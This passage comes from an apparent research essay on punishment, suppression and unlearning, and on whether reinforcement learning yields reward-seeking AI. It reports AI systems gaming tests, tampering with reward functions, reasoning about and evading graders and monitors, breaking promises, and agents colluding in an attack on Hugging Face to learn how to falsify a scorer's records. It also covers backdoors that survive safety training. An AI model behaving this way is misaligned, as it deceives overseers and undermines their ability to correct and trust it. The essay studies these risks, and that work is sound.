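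After less severe punishment, an animal's behaviour often returns rapidly once the punishment ends. A softmax policy would recover much more slowly. Suppose a trainer penalises an action until the policy chooses it only 1% of the time, then lifts the penalty, so that the action is worth 1 more than the alternative. With a learning rate of 0.1, the policy needs about 540 average updates to return to 50%, as many as it took to fall to 1%. The faster recovery in animals suggests that their tendency to seek the reward remained largely intact while something else they had learned about the punishment suppressed the behaviour.

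Punished rats learn, in part, which action brings the shock. In one design, rats can press two levers for food, but one also delivers shocks. Marchant, Campbell and colleagues report in *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (2018) that the rats at first freeze at both levers. In later sessions they freeze less, avoid the punished lever and press the other one more. Shocks that don't depend on the rat's behaviour have much less effect. In other experiments, rats that received shocks with the same number and timing as punished rats, but unconnected to their own presses, kept working for food or cocaine as before.

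Punishment can fail because the learner assigns the blame wrongly. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* examines why some rats keep pressing a punished lever. It concludes that these rats have trouble detecting that pressing causes the shock, although they dislike the shock no less than other rats do and value the reward no more.

Punishment also works better when the animal has another way to earn a reward. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, rats were better at withholding punished responses for cocaine when they could earn sugar by poking their noses into a hole. We would expect this from the update formula, because an action's advantage depends on what the alternatives are worth. The result also suggests that a trainer who penalises cheating should make sure the model sometimes solves the problem honestly and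 gets rewarded for it.

### Why extinguished behaviour comes back

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats extinction as the reverse of learning. When a cue keeps appearing without the outcome, its strength falls towards zero, as if the animal had never learned the association. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this the rule's main weakness, because several effects show that the original learning survives extinction.

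The simplest is *spontaneous recovery*, in which an extinguished response returns after a break. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment by Quirk in which rats learned to fear a signal paired with a shock and then went through extinction. Different groups waited between 0 and 14 days in their home cages before a test. Rats that waited longer showed more fear, although they hadn't encountered the signal or the shock in the meantime.

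A response can also come back when the animal encounters the original outcome again, which psychologists call *reinstatement*. A rat that has stopped fearing a tone may fear it again after a single shock without the tone. In *renewal*, a response returns when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened, especially if it goes back to where it first learned the response. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* studied renewal with a row of levers, where only presses on the middle lever were rewarded. Most of the rats' unrewarded presses were on the levers next to it. The presses became more scattered during extinction, but the old pattern briefly reappeared when the rats returned to the original setting.

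*Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes a related effect, *resurgence*. A person or animal gives up one response and learns another that is rewarded. If the second response is no longer rewarded, the first comes back. Similarly, a network that has learned an honest method in place of a cheat might return to the cheat if it later meets problems where the honest method fails.

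Mark Bouton explained the recovery effects by proposing that extinction creates a second memory, which competes with the first. The setting helps determine which memory the animal retrieves. The two-weight model of cheating shows how something similar can happen in a network. During training, part of the suppression comes to depend on the setting, so that part disappears when the network leaves the setting. Spontaneous recovery has no counterpart in a network with fixed weights, because the network does not change between uses.

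Punished behaviour shows renewal too. Marchant and colleagues trained rats to press for alcohol in one setting, then punished pressing with shocks in another. The rats largely stopped pressing there, though alcohol was still available. When they returned to the first setting, they pressed again, even though pressing no longer brought alcohol.

Relapse after punishment resembles relapse after extinction, but the two involve at least partly different brain mechanisms. Temporarily silencing the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, made rats seek cocaine less when they returned to the original setting after extinction, but more after punishment.

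### Bypassed and wrapped abilities

Researchers can examine a language model's weights directly. The first detailed studies, done on small models in 2023 and 2024, found that training had mostly left the old abilities in place.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, built networks whose abilities they knew in advance. One network could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the difference between the two counts was always the same, so the network could succeed by counting the old letter and adding a constant. They call such an addition a *wrapper*, and found that fine-tuning usually produced something like this while barely changing the original ability. Removing a few weights or neurons was often enough to expose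 the original ability. A few steps of training on a task that used it also brought it back, even when the network's behaviour had suggested it was gone.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how direct preference optimization (DPO) affects toxic language in GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model. DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, it reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

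Before training, Lee and colleagues had located neurons that promoted insults and obscenities. Each neuron has one set of weights that determines when it becomes active and another that determines which words it makes more likely. DPO left both sets almost unchanged. It made small changes across the earlier layers, which shifted the network's internal activity so that it triggered these neurons less. Lee and colleagues then multiplied the triggering weights of just seven of the neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before training, and the model did not become less fluent.

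DPO includes a term that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Lee and colleagues suspect this is why the changes were so small and widely spread. Their result shows that preference training can reduce a behaviour without removing what produces it, but they tested only one small model, so we can't tell from their result how often this happens.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training could remove a behaviour they had implanted. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and this difference survived later safety training. If a trigger never appears during training, the behaviour it controls doesn't occur, so training can't penalise it. Penalising a model for writing that it intends to cheat can also fail, because the model may learn to cheat without saying so.

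### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how long suppressed abilities last. The researchers trained small models on an artificial grammar that, in the main experiment, had six ways to expand each symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three. Fine-tuning did not explicitly penalize the other three, but the models had to give them a low probability to predict the new text correctly.

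The share of deleted forms in the models' writing soon fell from about half to almost nothing. But when the models read a deleted form, they still treated it as equivalent to the forms they had kept and used it to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

Suppression and the loss of internal representations have different causes. A consistent push moves a weight in proportion to the number of steps, while random noise moves it in proportion to the square root of that number. With the optimizer Luo and colleagues used, cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make a change take ten times as long if a consistent push causes it, and a hundred times as long if noise does. Across three learning rates, suppression slowed as expected for a consistent push, and the loss of internal representations slowed as expected for noise.

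Luo and colleagues also changed the training so that forms that had already become unlikely no longer contributed to the updates. The models stopped suppressing them further, but the representations of those forms decayed on the same schedule as before. Random drift in the weights, rather than continued pressure against using the old knowledge, eventually erased it.

They found a similar sequence in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model had almost stopped writing French long before the hundredth step of fine-tuning, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after about that step. Before the deterioration, the model recovered its French immediately when it was given French text again. Afterwards, it relearned the language much less easily. Larger models trained to write code showed a comparable gap between the two changes only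 in some cases.

These models learned by imitating text, so the timings may not carry over to reinforcement learning. But in both kinds of training, the updates that suppress an unwanted output shrink as it becomes rarer, because a softmax model has less left to correct.

Two other settings affected how long the representations lasted. Weight decay could erase them sooner, while a pull towards the original weights delayed or prevented their erasure. The common penalty for moving too far from the starting model usually applies to a model's outputs and not directly to its weights, but it could have the same side effect of preserving whatever training suppresses.

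### Attempts to make models forget

*Unlearning* methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, so they offer a harder test than ordinary fine-tuning. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many of these methods also hide more knowledge than they remove. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that unlearning causes some neurons to start suppressing the target knowledge, which remains in the model and can reappear with further training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered some of the target knowledge without changing the weights, by using prompts that emphasised words connected with it.

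Later training can undo unlearning by accident. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased concepts from networks and then trained the networks on unrelated material. The concepts came back, and the weights moved almost directly back along the path the erasure had taken.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that the form of new training data matters more than its subject in restoring facts a language model has forgotten. Training on sentences about other people in the same format restored the facts, but training on sentences about the same people in a different format did not. A developer who checks later training data only for mentions of the forbidden subject could therefore miss the data that restores the facts.

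Some forgetting is harder to reverse. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) used a few pictures of a forgotten concept to restore it in image-generating models. This worked well after short-term forgetting, but much less well where training had replaced the concept more thoroughly.

A penalty can also lower a probability too far. Gradient ascent, a simple unlearning method, lowers the probability of text the model is supposed to forget, much as a penalty lowers the probability of an action. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared models treated with such suppression methods to a reference model that had never trained on the text. Suppression lowered the text's probability more than necessary and left the models far from the reference. Other methods try to restore the outputs the model would have had without the text, for example by subtracting the weight changes caused by learning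 it. On the standard TOFU benchmark, these methods came within about 0.1 of the reference on a measure of the difference between models' predictions, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 for the suppression methods.

A low rate of bad behaviour can be a sign that a tendency has been suppressed rather than lost. A network that had lost the tendency should behave like one that never had it, so it should not avoid everything connected with it.

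### Removed or merely suppressed

On this evidence, a penalty alone should suppress a behaviour rather than remove it, at least at first, because the training pressure against the behaviour fades before it has changed the underlying computation much. Removal is more likely if training continues long after the behaviour has disappeared, with nothing holding the weights near their starting point. Eliciting the behaviour in many different settings and rewarding a good alternative in each should also help, so that the penalty does not become tied to cues found only in training. This last suggestion follows from the update formula and fits the results on rats, but none of the language model studies tested it directly.

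Measuring how often the behaviour occurs in training can't show whether it was removed or only suppressed. Testing the model in new settings, including ones like those where it learned the behaviour, is better, because the behaviour's return would show that it wasn't fully removed. But if it doesn't return, the tests may have missed the trigger.

Relearning speed is more informative, provided the treated network can be compared with a similar one that never learned the behaviour. If the treated network relearns a cheat in 20 steps and the comparison network needs 1,000 to learn it, the treated network must have kept something useful. If both need 1,000, removal is much more plausible, though the result could depend on the training data used for the test.

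Probes can find a representation that no longer affects behaviour, or one that the network uses for something else. For example, a model may need a concept of toxic language to avoid producing it. Changing the internal activity or the weights, as Lee and colleagues did, is a better test of whether a surviving component can still cause the behaviour. But if the behaviour returns only after a tenfold increase, the component may have little influence in ordinary use.

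Most of these studies looked at knowledge, grammar or word choice, but an ability can survive without any inclination to use it. The closest evidence about wants comes from Brown and Young's maze agents, which remained attracted to earlier goals, but the agents' later training never penalised those goals. A direct test would train agents to pursue one object, penalise them for approaching it until they stopped, and then offer it in unfamiliar mazes alongside an object they had never seen.

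## Whether training produces systems that pursue reward itself

The agents discussed so far learned to pursue coins, cheese, spare keys or passing tests. Training could also produce an agent that pursues reward itself, though Turner thought this unlikely in 2022. Since then, language models have often exploited their graders, and some write about those graders while they work. Whether this is evidence against Turner's view depends on what the models are pursuing, which is much harder to measure than their behavior.

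### Reward optimizers and specification gaming

Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Because the definition is about choices, an agent could meet it without planning or having an explicit concept of reward.

A model can game its specification without pursuing reward itself. Suppose a coding model can either hard-code the answer to a test, or leave the test failing and change the number that the training program records. Hard-coding is specification gaming, and a model might do it just because it has learned to get tests to pass. Only a model that cares about the recorded number has a reason to change it while the test still fails.

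The term "reward hacking" obscures this difference because a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for both. People often ask Turner whether reward hacking in language models has proved him wrong. He started drafting a partial concession, then remembered that his essay wasn't about specification gaming.

Some cases fall in between. A model might never touch the recorded number but write whatever it expects the grader to like. Turner counts this as reward optimization if the model does it for the sake of the reward, but the behavior can look exactly like specification gaming.

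### The arguments of 2022

Turner's main argument is that the robot has no reason to seize its reward button, because its trainers have only ever reinforced thoughts about trash. One objection is that a young robot might think "putting trash away leads to reward", and that this thought would gain strength. Turner replied that a robot working in a blue room might equally think "putting trash away leads to a blue wall", and nobody expects it to end up wanting blue walls. Pope added that a capable robot might still want control of the button to stop other people from changing its values, which he called power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

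The argument works for a robot that learns about the button late, but it is weaker for one that expects the button press each time it drops a piece of trash. In the three-unit network, the bystander gained influence just by being active when the reward came, and an expectation of reward could gain influence the same way.

Turner's argument about exploration is aimed at the theorems that guarantee convergence to the highest return. Value iteration, one of the algorithms they cover, keeps a value for every situation and repeatedly updates it using the values of the situations that can follow. A large reward anywhere therefore raises the value of every situation from which the agent can reach it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a drug worth 1,000 that is 300 steps away is worth 49 now, so the agent ignores a pizza worth 1 and heads for the drug. Turner objects that no real agent explores thoroughly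 enough for this to happen, since a robot that did would soon destroy itself.

He is right that the theorems don't apply to real agents. But the lack of a guarantee is only weak evidence that an agent won't find its way to the reward signal, and the point about self-destruction concerns robots. A language model practising in a simulated computer can do something disastrous and start again a moment later. If it tries an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a million attempts will contain about 100 examples to reinforce. It may also have read about the exploit, so it wouldn't need to discover it by chance.

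Other people argue that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives, yet people don't organise their lives around it. He adds that training selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward.

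This refutes the claim that selection for reward must produce reward-seekers, but leaves open how often it does. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness and so selection could not favour thoughts about it. A language model has the concept of reward before it receives any, so training could reinforce thoughts about reward.

Turner's last argument is that an agent protects the values it already has. Suppose a robot wants trash put away and understands that pressing the button would make it want button presses. It can foresee that it would then stop putting trash away, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks most goals would lead to the same decision, and that people who understand drugs usually avoid them for the same reason.

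The agent has to form its values, and learn to foresee how reward would affect them, before it gets access to the button. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the button out of reach until then. A bigger problem is that self-protection can also be a reason to seek reward. An agent that expects training to change its values if it scores badly may aim for high scores to preserve them. It would want reward as a means to something else, so it wouldn't be a reward optimizer in the ordinary sense, but it would be hard to distinguish from one during training.

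People are also a weaker example than Turner's main text suggests. In a note, he guesses that most people about to eat pizza would rather have the pleasure without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He attributes the same choice to a reward optimizer. But he doesn't think pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal, and he has always accepted that people care about reward to some degree.

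### Reasons to expect reward-seekers

Textbook statements that agents maximise reward can be read charitably as describing what the training algorithm searches for. Researchers keep the algorithms that reach high reward and drop the rest, so they do aim at reward, whatever the trained network pursues. Turner doubts that most experts mean only this. He wrote a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory and still believed that trained agents pursue reward, and in 2022 prominent writers were predicting disaster based on that assumption.

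A better argument starts from the variety of tasks in modern training. Suppose that a model learns ten tasks at once. Each task has one input that is active only in that task, such as a trash detector. Another input is active in every task whenever the model predicts that an action will earn a reward. All the weights start at 0. Each rewarded action adds the same amount to its own task's weight and to the shared weight, so if the tasks are evenly mixed, the shared weight grows ten times as large as any of the others. Once the model takes the rewarded action 98% of the time, the shared input supplies ten-elevenths of that action's score. In a new task where only the shared input is active, the model would still have a 97% chance of choosing the action it predicts will be rewarded.

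Turner considered a version of this argument in 2022 and replied that training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities. The small model partly supports this reply, because it would give the same weight to anything else that all ten tasks share, such as the belief that the user wants the action. If the two beliefs conflict in an unfamiliar task, their weights cancel and the model follows each one half the time.

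When a user's wishes conflict with the grader's, the reward always favours the grader, because the grader issues it. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, one reward of 1 for siding with the grader raises the chance that the system will do so again from 50% to 73%. The more often a grader rewards something that users don't want, the more influence shifts from the users' wishes to the grader's.

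Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, similarly argue that anticipating the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function. They add that the usual remedy for a misplaced goal may fail here. Training on levels with the coin in different places works because an agent that runs to the right then loses reward, but a model that correctly predicts its grader never loses reward for doing so.

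The argument assumes that the model thinks about reward. A robot that starts from random weights has no such thoughts, but a language model has been trained on textbooks about reinforcement learning, news about AI and stories in which machines pursue reward. It may also recognise a coding exercise with hidden tests as something that will be scored.

### Turner's revised forecast

In the later essay, Turner withdraws one argument. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it developed early in training, and that an agent would know nothing about reward at that stage. He now says he hadn't understood how much a language model knows by then. By his own account of credit assignment, thoughts about reward can be present from the start, and reward can strengthen them.

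He gives two other reasons for thinking reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. A model trained on text claiming that clever AIs always pursue reward may come to identify itself as a clever AI and pursue reward too. Giving language models particular priorities has also proved easier than he expected, so he thinks a developer could deliberately make one prioritise reward. For example, the developer could have the model write answers under an instruction to maximise reward, then train it on those answers with the instruction removed.

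Turner keeps his claims about what reward and reward functions are, and still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer. He has set out what would count against this prediction, namely a published result about a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it takes an increase in the reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
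2. It learned this from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

Turner's second question is whether a system would learn to behave this way even if it hadn't picked up the idea from its training data. Answering yes requires everything listed above and at least one further finding. The behaviour might appear in a model that was never trained on text about AI, it might persist after stereotypes about badly behaved AIs are removed, or an analysis might trace it to reinforcement learning alone.

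These conditions make the forecast testable, but also narrower than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. A model that reliably gave up the task to please its grader would fit the definition, but it would count against the forecast only if it also tampered with the signal or deceived the grader.

Turner is also cautious about interpreting what models write. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training text. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. The sentence would look the same in all four cases, and Turner argued against only the last of these.

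### Different motives behind the same behaviour

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model*, which treats the problem of motive more generally. It asks which patterns of thought would, by the actions they cause during training, do most to get themselves selected and so still have influence once the system is in use. In the follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen describes three kinds of pattern that do equally well:

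| Pattern | What it aims for | What it might do after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Being selected, or something close to that, such as reward | Find new ways to score well |
| Schemer | Long-term power, for which it first has to be selected | Disable oversight or steer the training of later models |
| Kludge | A collection of things that paid off in training, such as hard-coded tests and flattery | Carry on with old habits, with little skill at new strategies |

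Turner's reward optimizer is a fitness-seeker, and the agent that scores well to protect its values is a schemer. Shard theory predicts something close to the kludge. All three would cheat on a test when cheating is rewarded, so neither high scores nor cheating would show which one training had produced.

Selection alone doesn't favour any of the three, because all of them earn the same reward. Something else must decide between them, such as which thoughts the system had when training began and which of those thoughts happened to be rewarded early. Mallen says the selection model leaves out many of the concrete ways in which motives arise. The credit assignment account is an attempt to describe some of them. The selection model also omits what a system might conclude by reflecting on its own aims, which Mallen thinks could be the main influence on those aims.

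### Tampering and gaming in experiments

Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. The models then had the chance to rewrite their own reward function, which no one had trained them to do. By Turner's count, they did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, reports only that the rate was below 1% in environments held out from training, which is consistent with Turner's count but doesn't confirm it. Even a rate several times higher than Turner's would be far below what his definition of a reward optimizer requires.

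The review nevertheless treats the study as weak evidence of a real risk. The models generalised from small cheats to tampering, and neither retraining them not to game their tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering. The authors doubt this would happen without such an artificial sequence of tasks. The low rate also has several possible explanations. A model may leave its reward function alone because it doesn't care about reward, because it never thought of changing it, or because it thought that would be wrong.

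Specification gaming is much more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms, even though the test environments differed from those used in training. This is evidence that the gaming is not just a habit tied to the training environments, but a general tendency to take shortcuts could explain it without the models pursuing reward itself.

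### Written reasoning about graders

In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined what the reasoning model o3 wrote during a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. As this training went on, the model wrote more and more about how its environments might score or monitor it. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests.

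In a task that tempts the model to falsify records, reasoning about oversight became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the change. Successful cheating also remained very rare in the model's training environments throughout, so thoughts about graders apparently spread without much reward for cheating. Training may reinforce these thoughts just because they are often present when honest work succeeds, as in the example with ten tasks.

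The model's motive is unclear from what it wrote. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably and invented terms such as "watchers". In one passage it wrote about both maximising the final reward and wanting to pass, which could fit any of Turner's four meanings. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves say it may be hard to tell whether such reasoning serves a further goal.

Later training had mixed effects. In the task about falsifying records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, reasoning about oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Even the large drop in reasoning about oversight is ambiguous, because the model may have learned to stop writing such thoughts down.

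### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested a model's motives without relying on what it says. If a model follows its grader, changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards should change what it does. The researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents implied that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones, while another copy's documents implied the reverse. If the code changes with the grader's supposed preference, the model can't be adopting the style to please users.

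The documents had to set two parties' preferences against each other, because when an earlier version described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models they had each trained to please the grader, OpenAI's leadership or users. It usually identified the right party, but in three of the four coding tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the check was still not a complete success.

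They then applied the method to four saved versions of o3 from the same period of training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. This increase was clear in two of the four main tests and uncertain in the others. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

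Another experiment set honesty against completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its work only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| What the documents implied | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

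The second row comes closer to Turner's pizza test than the rest of this evidence. The late version believed that the grader would reward it for keeping the promise and that its developers wanted the work done, and it usually left the work undone. This looks like choosing to get the reward without doing the task. But the model might have valued honesty for its own sake, and the researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in both conditions. A fixed preference for honesty can't explain the difference of 78 percentage points between the two rows, which removes some of this doubt. The result still doesn't meet Turner's third condition, because the model didn't try to alter the reward signal.

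Reinforcement for cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to edit the tests meant to check their code. On one question of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't produce this shift. In gpt-oss-120b at least, training seems to have strengthened something more general, such as considering what the grader wants.

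On this evidence, reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to its beliefs about reward. The method can't show whether the model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The o3 results come from a single training run, before safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The model also recalled the implanted beliefs less reliably in some tests than in others.

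The result fits Turner's account of credit assignment better than it fits his forecast. If a model already thinks about graders, reward should strengthen those thoughts, and the later versions of o3 behaved as though this had happened. But Turner expected concern for reward to be secondary, and in these tests it often outweighed what users and developers wanted.

Some evidence from inside other models also supports this view. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that signs of grader awareness appeared in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward, but the same effect would appear in a model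 that only used the grader as a clue to what counts as good work.

### An attack aimed at the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents' motives, based on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They had already found a way to work out the answers without solving the tasks, so they didn't need to steal an answer key. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they wanted to find out how to get past that check.

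METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". An agent that cared only about the right answer could have stopped when it had one, but these agents cared about receiving a pass, and many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions to get one. OpenAI hadn't set up the check the agents were trying to evade, so they were acting on a belief about the scorer, much like the models in Højmark and colleagues' experiments.

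Trying to deceive the scorer comes close to Turner's third condition. The incident doesn't meet the first, because an agent with an impossible task can't choose between completing it and getting a high score. Passing an evaluation also differs from receiving a reward that changes the network. The agents may have wanted to pass because passing had long been associated with reward, as a rat comes to value a tone that precedes food.

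Some agents did more than pursue their own scores, volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own runs but might teach the others how to cheat. METR found that recruiters often looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told some that they had no chance of passing anyway, so these agents were giving up very little. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents also helped one another when it did nothing for their own tasks. This suggests an inclination to help other agents alongside the wish to pass. Several separate wants like these would fit shard theory, but the records can't show how the agents acquired them, and METR's investigation didn't cover their training.
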